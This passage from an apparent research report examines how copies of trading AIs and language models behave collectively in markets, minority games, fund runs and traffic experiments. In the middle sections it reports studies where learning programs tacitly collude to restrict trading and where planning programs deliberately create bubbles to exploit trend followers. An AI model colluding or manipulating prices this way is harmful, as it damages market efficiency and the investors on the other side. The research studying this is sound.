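These copies follow an anchored strategy, but they still overshoot because each sends its whole order before it can see what the others have done. If each copy sent only a fraction f of its order before checking the price again, the multiplier would be 1 − fN/2, and a hundred copies would not overshoot if f were 2% or less. But trading this slowly gives faster traders time to buy first.

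A copy could also allow for the others by guessing how many there are. If it assumes M traders in total, it buys s/((M + 1)λ), and the price settles as long as N is below 2(M + 1). With a guess of 100, the price settles for up to 201 copies. A broker knows how many copies it runs for its own customers, but not how many its competitors run.

The result is different if the copies learn from past trades. Suppose four copies always place equal orders, and each estimates its own price impact by comparing its orders with the price changes that followed. A copy that bought 500 shares saw the price rise by $20, so it estimates that each share it buys raises the price by four cents, not one. It then buys $10/(2 × $0.04) = 125 shares, the same number a cartel member would buy. The price stops overshooting and closes half of the remaining gap each round, although no copy detects the others.

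### A small correction in the minority game

In the minority game, Marsili and colleagues found that players can calm the market by allowing only for their own tiny effect on it. Players in the standard game score the strategies they did not use as if using them would not have changed the result. Suppose 51 of 101 players buy, and one of these buyers has an unused strategy that would have sold. The 50 sellers won because they were the minority, so the player gives this strategy a point. But if the player had sold, there would have been 51 sellers, and they would have lost. Unused strategies therefore look better than they are, and players keep switching to them and doing worse than they expected.

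The size of this error follows from the payoff, −a × A. A includes the player's own action, which always lowers the player's payoff by one point because −a × a = −1. An unused strategy agrees with the player's action about half the time, so on average its score does not include this loss. The strategy in use is therefore at a disadvantage of one point per round. Marsili and colleagues corrected for this by adding a bonus, η (eta), to the score of the strategy in use. With η = 0 the players are "naive", as in the standard game, and η = 1 removes the disadvantage.

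One point is very little in a market where net order flow is often in the hundreds. Yet in the crowded region, where many players share few strategies, volatility per trader dropped abruptly as soon as η rose above zero. It could drop by several orders of magnitude where players had been switching sides together. Outside the crowded region, the change was gradual.

The bonus works because it stops players switching between strategies. Without it, many different mixtures of strategies leave the market equally unpredictable, and players can drift from one to another. Even a tiny bonus makes them settle, and their orders then largely offset each other. Players also earn more on average as η rises towards 1, so self-interest is enough reason to adopt the correction. If η is above 1, a player may stick with a poor strategy that happened to do well early on.

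This remedy works only if the players have different strategies. Exact copies with the same strategies and scores would all choose the same side and lose N points each, so a one-point bonus would make no difference. In the share-buying example, the price overshoots even though each copy allows for its own effect, so copies have to allow for the effect of the whole group.

The result for positive η comes from simulations and an approximate calculation. Marsili and colleagues call their model a toy market, and they doubt that its assumptions about behaviour fit financial traders.

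### When trading programs learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs can learn to behave like a cartel without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table of how profitable every order size has been in every situation. It usually picks the order size with the best record in the current situation but sometimes tries one at random, and does so less often as training continues.

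The market resembles Kyle's, with a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, in every round. In the main experiments, two programs know what the asset is worth. They trade alongside random traders, a market maker, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. The programs remember the previous round's price and value but never see each other's orders. Training lasted between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

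With two traders, competitive orders close two-thirds of the gap between price and value, and cartel orders close half. The programs often learned to trade less than the competitive amount and earned more as a result. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens.

The first resembles a cartel that punishes cheats. Both programs place small orders as long as the price moved only moderately in the last round. If it moved further than small orders would explain, both switch to large orders for a while, which cuts their profits. This works only if each program can roughly infer from prices what the other did, which requires few random orders and many investors who ignore news. Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial intelligence".

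They call the other way "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the random traders are also buying. It pays a high price, loses a lot of money and lowers the value its table gives to large orders. It then rarely tries them again, so it never discovers that it was unlucky. After a lucky large order, the program keeps placing large orders until more typical results correct its estimate. Over time the programs stop placing large orders that would have been profitable. This happens when random orders dominate the price, or when few investors ignore news.

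Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that the programs reached collusive profits when there was little random trading and when there was a lot, but not at levels in between. In both cases, collusion made prices less informative, increased mispricing and reduced liquidity. Such a market could look calm because prices respond less to news, even though its tracking error is larger than under competition.

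The experiment by Dou and colleagues could not have shown the opposite problem, in which each program allows only for its own effect on prices and so trades too much. The programs chose among 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel amount to slightly above the competitive one. With two traders, the order that allows only for one's own effect is 50% larger than the competitive order, so the programs could not choose it.

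Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders grew. The share-buying example helps to explain this, since a member of a larger cartel gains more by cheating. Two colluding traders buy 250 shares each and make $1,250 each. If one secretly buys 375, it makes $1,406, or 12.5% more. In a cartel of a hundred, each member buys five shares and makes $25, but a single cheat could buy about 252 shares and make $638.

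This might protect a market with many independently trained programs, but it protects less against copies. The programs in the experiment used the same learning method, but each built up its own table. Copies have identical parameters, so a change that makes one copy trade more in some situation makes the others trade more too, and there may be no single cheat. Artificial stupidity works without punishment. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, attributes it to "homogenized learning biases among algorithms", and copies of one trained program have the same biases from the start.

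Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that collusion requires an agreement and that wrongdoing requires intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain in the short term by trading more, at the others' expense. The disagreement matters for the law, since regulators usually look for evidence of communication or intent, but it does not change the effect on prices.

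### Planning ahead and exploiting trend followers

The programs in that study react to what has just happened. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), Dou's second project with Goldstein and Ji, examines programs that also anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. Its market includes both trend followers and traders who have limited means to correct the price.

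When good news raises an asset's value, the planning programs buy more than the news justifies. The trend followers see the price rise and buy too. The programs then sell to them at the inflated price, and the price falls back to fair value. For example, the programs might push a share worth $110 up to $113, wait until trend followers have taken it to $118, and sell on the way down. They can do the reverse after bad news.

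The programs have to overcome two obstacles to do this together. Once the price is far too high, each has an incentive to abandon the plan. If one disrupts the plan early, no large bubble forms, and the others have little means of punishing it. In the simulations, the programs overcame both obstacles by learning more elaborate versions of the rule that punishes large price moves, again without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they created and exploited bubbles.

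In the share-buying example, overshooting is a mistake that costs the copies money, but in Dou's simulations the programs overshoot on purpose and profit from it. So a trader that knows fair value may not steady the price if it can also predict how trend followers will react.

Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets because a program, unlike a person, has no awareness of whether it is in a laboratory. However, what a program learns depends on the market in which it trains. In these experiments, a few programs trained together with a fixed set of other traders, whereas real trend followers might notice that they keep losing money and stop. The experiments are also weak evidence about language models that trade for retail customers, since these reason from a written prompt and do not build up a table of profits.

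### Learning and reasoning in a run on a fund

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compare Q-learning programs with language models in the same game. Fifty investors each own one share in a mutual fund. Thirty of them decide whether to redeem, which means taking $1 now, or stay invested. The other 20 always stay. To pay $1 to someone who redeems, the fund has to sell $1.25 of its assets, because they are hard to sell quickly. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

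2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ (theta) measures how well the fund's investments are doing. With θ at 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly $1 if 20 others do, and only 79 cents if all 29 others do.

When copies buy an underpriced share, each purchase makes the next one less attractive, whereas each redemption from the fund gives the others more reason to redeem. If θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always best, and if it is above about 0.77, staying is always best. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do, and either everyone redeeming or everyone staying can be an equilibrium.

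All 30 Q-learning programs redeemed when θ was below about 0.56, and all 30 stayed when it was higher. An investor would switch at this point if it expected every other investor to decide by tossing a coin.

Anand and colleagues then changed the fund's investments to return $2 per dollar with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. Many more of the programs redeemed, even when θ was above 0.77 and staying was clearly better on average. A program that stays and receives nothing lowers the value for staying in its table, and eventually stops trying it. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after the cat that gets burned once and never sits on a stove again.

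In the trading experiment, the same bias led to artificial stupidity and raised the programs' profits, but here it causes a run on a healthy fund and leaves the investors worse off. Slower learning only delayed the run. It helped more to make the bad outcome less extreme, by letting investors who stayed recover 75 cents per dollar after a default. The programs then switched to staying at a value of θ about 0.2 lower, and no longer redeemed when staying was always best.

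For the language-model version, Anand and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 model for 30 separate decisions, using identical prompts and the setting that minimises randomness in word choice, so these investors are copies in the strict sense. They all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high, but in the middle range some redeemed and others stayed.

The model's written reasoning helps explain the split. Some copies stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they assumed that each investor was equally likely to redeem or stay, or because they were preparing for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between runs apparently led the same model to reason differently. The risk of default made almost no difference, because the copies calculated the average return instead of learning from bad luck.

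The copies allowed for their combined effect. With θ at 0.6, for instance, they correctly calculated that staying stops being worthwhile once 20 others redeem. But the prompt told them how many investors there were and how each redemption affected the payoff, neither of which a copy trading in a real market knows. The prompt also did not mention that the other investors were the same model, which could change how a copy should reason.

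The wording of the prompt also affected decisions. When Anand and colleagues removed all reference to funds and labelled the options "Action A" and "Action B", fewer copies chose the action equivalent to redeeming. The researchers suggest that mentioning money may make the model more cautious. A broker that writes one standard prompt for all its customers could shift thousands of decisions through its wording.

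In another version, the investors did not know θ but each received a slightly different estimate of it. The copies now all expected the others to redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and followed the same rule themselves. In one case where θ was 0.55 and estimates could be off by up to 0.05, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. The copies' redemptions closely matched the theoretical prediction, whereas Q-learning programs with equally imprecise estimates redeemed too often.

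Anand and colleagues conclude that supervisors need to know which AI designs investors use, since two designs with the same goal can behave very differently. They tested only one language model, on a single decision with no chance to learn from the result. Still, their experiment suggests that a designer should check how a trading program learns from rare losses and what information it has about the other traders. If a broker gives its copies slightly different estimates of fair value, their joint behaviour might be easier to predict than if they all used the same estimate.

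## What changes when traders share parameters and not only a rule

Two minority-game players who follow the same strategy always make the same choice, but copies of a language model can choose differently because each makes its own random draws. How much these differences help the market depends on how strongly the news pushes all the copies to the same side.

### The same odds with separate draws

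Suppose half of all news favours buying and half favours selling. Every copy buys with probability p on buy news and 1 − p on sell news, and each makes its own random draw.

A copy's average action on buy news is p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1), which equals 2p − 1. On sell news it is −(2p − 1). Once the news is out, the copies' draws are unrelated, so the average product of two copies' actions is the product of their averages. This is (2p − 1)² for both kinds of news. Overall, each copy buys as often as it sells, so the correlation between two copies is

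ρ = (2p − 1)²

With a thousand copies, the formula σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ then gives these results:

| Probability p of following the news | Correlation ρ | Volatility per trader σ²/N | Typical imbalance (orders) | Effective number of traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 161 | 401 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Copies with identical parameters can still place different orders. Let p be the probability that a copy places the model's more likely order. At p = 0.5, the orders of 1,000 copies are as independent as coin tosses, and at p = 0.7, about 300 copies trade against the other 700. All the copies place the same order only at p = 1, when the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

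The variance also splits into two parts:

σ² = (2p − 1)²N² + 4p(1 − p)N

The first part, 160,000 at p = 0.7, comes from the shared response to the news, and the second, 840, comes from the private draws. The draws make it hard to predict what any one customer's agent will do, but they hardly affect the total, and even less as the number of copies grows. Copies trade almost independently only if they almost ignore the news. For the draws to contribute at least as much as the shared response, p has to be below about 0.516 with a thousand copies and 0.5005 with a million.

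Most models will be surer about some news than other news. One model might follow the news 75% of the time whatever the news is, giving its copies a correlation of 0.25. Another might be certain about half of all news and undecided about the rest. It also follows the news 75% of the time on average, but its copies have a correlation of 0.5 because ρ is the average of 1 and 0. A researcher who recorded only how often copies followed the news would miss this difference, and would not see that the second model's copies sometimes all trade the same way.

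The draws also have to be private. Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed. If a broker's software gives every copy the same seed, the copies' correlation is 1 even at p = 0.5. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which agents try to choose at random after reading the same input.

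### Networks that learn from the same results

So far the parameters have stayed fixed, but a developer might keep training a trading model on market results. *Dynamics of Interacting Neural Networks* (Kinzel, Metzler and Kanter, 1999) studies a minority game in which every player is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. A perceptron has one weight for each of the last M rounds. It multiplies each weight by +1 if buyers won that round and −1 if sellers did, adds up the results, and buys if the total is positive.

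After each round, every network adjusts its weights towards the winning side:

new weight = old weight − (η/M) × x × S

Here x is the past result that the weight belongs to, S is the side most players have just chosen, and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. All players see the same history and the same result, so every network makes the same change.

For example, two networks might each remember two rounds, with η/M equal to 0.1. The first has weights of 0.6 and −0.2, and the second has −0.1 and 0.4. Buyers won the last two rounds, so the totals are 0.4 and 0.3, and both networks buy. Most other players also buy, and the buyers lose. Both networks subtract 0.1 from each weight, which lowers the totals for this history to 0.2 and 0.1 but leaves their weights as far apart as before. If the adjustments continue in this direction, the second network will start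 selling before the first.

Kinzel and colleagues gave the networks different random starting weights and worked out the resulting correlation between their choices:

ρ = 1 − (2/π) × arccos[(c − 1/(N − 1))/(c + 1)]

c = (πη²/16) × (1 + √(1 + 16(π − 2)/(πNη²)))

The number c measures how large the part of the weights that all networks share is, compared with the differences between them. When η is close to 0, so is c, and ρ is very slightly negative, at about −2/(πN). The variance is then

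σ² = (1 − 2/π)N ≈ 0.363N

which is well below the N of coin tossing. As η increases, c grows without limit, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1, and its arccosine approaches 0. The correlation therefore approaches 1 and σ² approaches N². For a thousand networks, the formula gives:

| Learning rate η | Correlation ρ | Volatility per trader σ²/N | Typical imbalance (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
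| Close to 0 | −0.0006 | 0.36 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 183 | 427 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 858 | 926 |

After a loss, small shared adjustments make only the nearly undecided networks change sides, but large ones soon outweigh the networks' starting differences, so most change sides together. In *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* (Metzler, 2002), a doctoral thesis, the whole market then behaves almost like one network that keeps learning the opposite of its last answer.

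The formula assumes a long memory and replaces the real history with random inputs, but simulations with real histories gave similar results. The outcome also depends on which results the networks learn from. Kinzel, Metzler and Kanter report in *Interacting Neural Networks* that when only the losing networks adjusted their weights, they clustered and σ² grew in proportion to N². When only the winners adjusted, the networks spread out. A developer who trains a model mainly on its losing trades could therefore make different versions of it more alike, though perceptrons are far too simple to show that this would happen with a language model.

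### Networks that start out identical

Networks that begin with the same weights stay identical, because every update changes them by the same amount. σ² is therefore N², as in any market of identical players, however small the learning rate is. The low variance of 0.363N depends entirely on the networks starting with different weights.

Researchers who train groups of cooperating programs often give them all one shared network because this speeds up training. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) points out that programs sharing a network cannot learn different behaviour from identical inputs. The usual remedy is to add an identifier to each program's input, and the paper proves that this allows the programs to reach the best possible behaviour. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*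 (2025) recommends the same remedy. In a minority game, odd-numbered copies could buy while even-numbered ones sell, and the orders would balance almost perfectly, but only if training has taught the network how to use the identifier.

Kinzel and colleagues found that learning rates can be another source of differences between networks. When each network drew its own random learning rate in every round, σ² was again 0.363N. Separate learning rates would also make networks that began with equal weights diverge.

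Customers who use the same commercial model usually have the same version. When the developer updates it, all their agents change together, so further training does not make the agents differ from one another.

### Winners stay and some losers switch

Identical players can diverge after one random draw if they remember what they did. *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game* (Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, 2000) proposes a rule in which a player who wins makes the same choice in the next round, and a player who loses switches sides with a small probability r. All players use the same rule and the same r, but after the first round they act on different records.

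The result depends on x, the average number of players who switch per round, which is about rN/2. When x is small compared with N,

σ² = 1 + 4x + 4x²/3

Suppose there are 1,001 players and one loser switches per round on average, so r is 0.2%. The variance is then 6.3, so the typical imbalance is 2.5 orders, compared with 32 if the players tossed coins. If half of the losers switch each time, the imbalance rises to about 335. If all of them switch, all 1,001 players end up on the same side, lose, and switch back together.

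When r is low, a market that starts out unbalanced settles slowly, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square root of N. Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, made the rule much faster by letting players see the size of the imbalance as well as which side won. The losers then choose r so that about enough of them switch to balance the two sides.

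Suppose all 1,001 players buy. Ideally about 500 would switch, so each switches with probability one half, and the next split might be 516 to 485. Now about 15 should switch, so each of the 516 losers switches with probability of about 3%. The number who actually switch will be around 15, give or take four, which leaves an excess of only a few players. Each round reduces the excess to roughly its square root, so even a complete herd disperses within a few rounds.

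Dhar and colleagues also asked whether a player could gain by ignoring the rule. For every split except the most even, 501 to 500, they found a switching probability that gives no player a reason to ignore the rule. If the split is 502 to 499, for instance, an average of 1.15 losers should switch. A loser then has a 32% chance of winning the next round whether it switches or stays, and a winner does best by staying.

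### When each player knows the others reason alike

Suppose 501 players have bought and 500 have sold, and one of the losing buyers considers switching. If nobody else moves, there will be 501 sellers, and the player will lose again. If another buyer moves, the player will win by staying put. So staying is at least as good as switching. All 501 buyers reach this conclusion, so nobody moves, and the same 501 lose in every round.

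This is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Sasidevan and Dhar call it a trapping state. Orders balance as closely as possible, but the losers have followed the worst possible advice for them. Programs that learn by trial and error can end up in a similar position. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that most Q-learning players in a minority game settle on one side, while a single "pathetic individual" keeps switching, which benefits all the other players but not itself.

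Sasidevan and Dhar blame the assumption that one player can change strategy while the others keep theirs. Players who are equally rational and have the same information will all reason the same way. Each should therefore choose the switching probability that is best when everyone in the same position uses it. Sasidevan and Dhar call the result a co-action equilibrium.

When two of three players have bought and lost, and the third has sold and won, the seller stays and each buyer switches with probability r.

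- If exactly one buyer switches, the other is alone on its side and wins.
- If both stay, the seller wins again.
- If both switch, all three are sellers and nobody wins.

A buyer therefore wins with probability (1 − r) × r, which is highest at r = ½, where it equals one quarter. Nash reasoning gives the buyer no chance. Knowing that the other player thinks the same way improves on this only if private randomness lets the two act differently. Without it, r would have to be 0 or 1, and the buyer's chance would again be zero.

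Players who also care about later rounds should switch less often. In the long run, each of the three wins a fraction 1/(3 + 4r²) of the rounds. This is 25% at r = ½, no better than coin tossing, and 32.9% at r = 0.1, close to the maximum of one third. At r = 0.1, however, a winner keeps its place for about five rounds on average, so the losers may have to wait several rounds to win.

Larger groups need much more patience. When five or seven players care mainly about the next round, they go back to choosing almost at random, because winners who expect the losers to switch have a reason to switch too. By Sasidevan and Dhar's formula for large groups, 1,001 players would have to look about 125 rounds ahead before a calmer arrangement benefited everyone. That figure assumes the change comes in stages, as it does with five and seven players, and Sasidevan and Dhar could not rule out a different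 strategy that would work when players look less far ahead.

Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, extend the idea to other games and answer an objection by the game theorist Ken Binmore. Binmore argued that such reasoning allows only outcomes in which everyone acts alike, which amounts to making one decision for the whole group. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players share a strategy but not necessarily an action, so every outcome remains possible. Identical reasoning is still a strong assumption for people. It is more plausible for copies, which run the same model, although different prompts could lead them to different strategies.

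In the share-buying example, co-action reasoning would lead a hundred copies to the cartel outcome without communication or punishment. The price would stop at $105, halfway to the fair value of $110, unless other traders stepped in.

Sasidevan and Sinha also allow for several groups. Players use co-action reasoning within their own group, and each group treats the others as opponents. In a market with copies of two models, each model's copies might hold back among themselves but compete with the other model's copies.

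*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested how language models play when they have information that they are playing against themselves, in about 53,000 games. This information helped in games where both players benefit from choosing the same action. It hurt in games where they had to choose different actions, because the copies shared the same reasoning and had no reliable way to decide which of them should do what, so the information could push both towards the same choice.

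### Obstacles in real markets

Sasidevan and Dhar assume that every player knows N and the exact split in each past round, which copies in a real market do not. Rough estimates may be good enough, though. In *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game* (Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2011), players only guessed the excess number of players on the crowded side. If the guesses were close enough, the market still reached the smallest possible imbalance. As the guesses got worse, the imbalance gradually increased. Part of the reason is that if players overestimate the excess by 50%, too many switch, but the new excess on the other side is, on average, only half as large as the old one. If they overestimate it by more than 100%, the imbalance grows.

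The rules are also designed for markets in which everyone follows them. A few players who choose at random do little harm, and Biswas and colleagues found that a single one can get the market out of the trapping state. In Metzler's calculations, when few players switch per round, the disturbance random players cause depends on their number, not their share of the market. But this holds only if the players who don't follow the rule make choices unrelated to those of the players who do. Trend followers, who react to the same price moves, could be far more disruptive.

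Another problem is cheating, which Sasidevan and Dhar argue cannot benefit fully rational players, since any player who thinks of cheating must expect all the others to think of it too. This reasonably describes copies with identical prompts, but customers write their own prompts. A customer who tells an agent never to switch after a loss will gain whenever other customers' agents switch. If enough customers do this, the market returns to the trap.

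Traders may also refuse to leave decisions to chance. Sasidevan and Dhar themselves say that hedge fund managers cannot use random strategies. A manager would struggle to explain to a client that the fund kept a falling share because of a random draw. A broker would also face complaints if two customers with the same model, instructions and shares had very different results.

Even if everyone accepted random draws, they would be a clumsy way to correct a price. In the share-buying example, competing copies should buy about 1,000 shares between them. Suppose each of the hundred copies can buy only 500 shares or none. Two of them should then buy, so each buys with a probability of 2%. The chance that exactly two buy is 27%, and *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) shows that no amount of training can improve on this if the copies choose independently. There is a 13% chance that none buys and the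 price does not move. If all hundred copies can buy ten shares each, the price reaches $110 without any randomness. Copies that can divide their orders therefore have less need to act differently, provided they know roughly how many others are buying. Private draws are more useful when a choice is all-or-nothing, such as whether to redeem a share in a fund.

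## How alike copies of language models act in tests

Copies of a language model could in theory act differently from one another by each making its own random choice. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether they do so when it would benefit them.

### When matching answers lose

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States the same 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a colour, a city or a positive number. There were three conditions:

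- Picking. Any valid answer would do.
- Coordination. Players won a reward only if another player of the same kind gave the same answer.
- Divergence. Players won a reward only if the other player gave a different answer.

Each model did every task 50 times in each condition, always in a new conversation. The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match.

| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
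|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 8% |

When given an incentive to differ, the copies agreed less than half as often as in the picking condition, but still about seven times as often as people did. Their written reasoning usually included a sensible plan to choose something obscure, but copies that reason alike will often think of the same obscure thing.

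The models varied widely in how often their copies matched. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time in the divergence condition, while two copies of Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable Google model, matched 93%.

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to reduce agreement between copies. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. More randomness in word choice helped, as did asking each copy to play a person with a particular age and job, but people still did better. Having the model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better, reducing agreement from 26% to 12% in the 14 models tested this way. So the models could produce enough different answers but did not use them well without help.

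An agreement rate of 27% is high for tasks with dozens or thousands of valid answers. Two traders who toss coins to decide between buying and selling agree half the time, but random picks from dozens of options would rarely match. The closest parallel in trading is a customer who asks an agent to suggest a stock, where copies may keep suggesting the same few out of thousands. The answers date from November 2025, and newer models might do better.

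There is some evidence that copies of a model act alike, at least in pairs. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tested 13 models in games where each was told that the other player was the same model. A score of 0 meant the payoff predicted by standard game theory, 1 the best joint result and −1 the worst. In two-player games that reward different actions, several of the 11 downloadable models scored below −0.5, while the two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well. Larger downloadable models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The downloadable models also played in teams of two or three, and when each player had three actions, almost all of them scored below 0 in most games. The commercial models did not take the team tests, so their success in pairs may not extend to larger groups.

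### Two roads and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested a crowd. They had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, play commuters who choose between two identical roads every morning. The travel time on a road, in minutes, is

20 + 80 × (the share of drivers who choose it)

Every trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly, but if almost all of them choose one road, their trips take nearly 100. Each copy received its own road choices and travel times from the last five days, and the prompt asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The four conditions differed only in the morning's traffic message, and each had ten runs of 60 days.

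Travel times can be converted into the effective number of traders used earlier, here drivers. If each road is the busier one equally often, the formula for travel time gives

average travel time = 60 + 40/(effective number of drivers)

Fifty drivers who toss coins take 60.8 minutes on average, and a crowd that always moves as one takes 100.

| Morning message | Average travel time | Typical split | Effective number of drivers |
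|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 49 to 1 | 1.1 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | 37 to 13 | 3.6 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | 32 to 18 | 10 |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | 48 to 2 | 1.1 |

Without a message, the copies moved back and forth between the roads together, though each saw only its own results. In one run, 29 drivers were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 drivers ended up on the same road. After that, nearly all the drivers changed roads every morning. These are the same swings that occur in the crowded minority game.

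The tip worked well because only about half of the copies followed it. The warning was one extra sentence saying that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Only 4% of the copies then took that road. The road was therefore almost empty again the next day, so the next tip recommended it and the copies avoided it again. In one run, 89% of the copies' written explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

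With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the busy road takes 95 minutes but would have taken 26 by being the only one to switch. In the minority game's trapping state, by contrast, no loser can gain by switching alone. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and none escaped.

Because the crowd stays on one road, this is a constant imbalance of the kind that σ² does not capture.

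The copies' behaviour depended heavily on the current message. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with yesterday's travel times after 30 days, at least 96% of the copies took the empty road the next morning and jammed it. Over the following days, the average travel time fell to about 70 minutes. When they kept the warning and added yesterday's times, the average fell only from 95 to 86 minutes. Most copies still avoided the faster road with both travel times in the message.

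Warning only some of the drivers worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, the average journey took 65 minutes when five copies received the warning and 15 received yesterday's times, compared with 95 minutes when all received the warning and 71 when all received the times. The different prompts split copies of one model into a crowd and an anticrowd, which mostly chose opposite roads. About 70% of the copies that see yesterday's times choose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those that see the warning, so a mixture with 30% warned sends about half of all drivers to each road.

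### Which models lock onto one road

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted to the warning in the same direction, but neither settled on one road in any of its five runs. With both models, the share of copies following the tip fell from about 25% to 13%. Average travel time rose by about three minutes for Claude and five for Gemini. The increase was small partly because the copies' choices also varied less from day to day with the warning.

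Reasoning had opposite effects on two models. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, its average with the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75, and no run locked. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, did not lock when it answered without reasoning, but at its default reasoning setting it locked in all ten runs, including the five with only the tip. Its average with the tip alone was 92 minutes. A broker therefore could not assume that a newer model or more reasoning would solve the problem. More randomness in GPT-5.4 mini's word choice made almost no difference.

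Ezaki and colleagues did not mix different models in one group, so their experiment does not show whether variety would have prevented the jams.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for short travel times. Six groups received the previous day's travel times and six received the tip with the warning. They averaged 62.0 and 61.8 minutes, about what 20 people tossing coins would average. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini copies averaged 73 and 96 minutes.

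Some people followed the tip on most days, others avoided it on most days, and they largely kept these habits throughout the game. The copies, by contrast, differed from each other hardly more than they would by chance. Lasting differences between people may therefore have kept traffic balanced across the roads, although the experiment cannot prove it.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with copies in 24 groups of 20. Every group received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

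| Copies in a group of 20 | People who followed the tip | Average for people | Average for copies | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 91% | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

The people gradually learned to take the road that the copies avoided. They could still balance the traffic when there were ten copies, but not when there were 15, because even if all five people took the emptier road, the 15 copies would still be on the other.

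This resembles a market in which independent traders profit by taking the other side of the copies' orders. It suggests that a minority of copies may cause little disruption, but that the customers who own them may lose money. The comparison between group sizes is not perfectly controlled, because group size was linked to the order in which people arrived.

### A small pilot of the minority game

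The experiment by Chong and colleagues is closer to the theory but much smaller, with 11 agents, one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs per setting. In the threshold formula given earlier, the share at which Gemini 3.1 Pro loses its advantage over the weaker Flash-Lite depends on ε, the weaker players' lean towards one side, and q, the probability that a stronger player chooses the other side. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 from games with only weak players, and q at 0.737 from games with a single strong player. These estimates give a predicted threshold of 0.14, or between one and two players out of 11. The estimate of ε is uncertain, because players with no preference would have produced an estimate of 0.022 on average.

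Past the threshold, the strong players would lose if they all kept making the same choice, but would keep a small advantage if they split between the two sides. Six strong players would trail the weak ones by 0.30 points per round if they all chose the same side, and lead by 0.36 if they split. They trailed by 0.33. With two or three strong players, the measured gap was close to zero, whereas splitting would have given them a lead of more than 0.2. The copies did not split at any share tested.

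Volatility per trader (σ²/N) was 1.00 when no players ran the stronger model (Pro), 0.89 when one did, 1.60 when six did and 2.59 when all 11 did. The all-Pro group also lost more, at 0.40 points per player per round compared with 0.26 for the group with no Pro players. If the all-Pro group's correlation of 0.16 held among a thousand copies, which no one has tested, volatility per trader would be about 161.

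Chong and colleagues then gave every player a private random number in each round, which they could use or ignore. The correlation between strong players fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. With six, volatility per trader fell from 1.60 to 1.06. The strong players did not regain their advantage, and a single strong player lost its advantage.

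One reason is that the right amount of randomness depends on how many copies are playing. By the pilot's formula, each strong player should replace at least this fraction of its choices with coin tosses:

1 − 2ε(1 − f)/((2q − 1)f)

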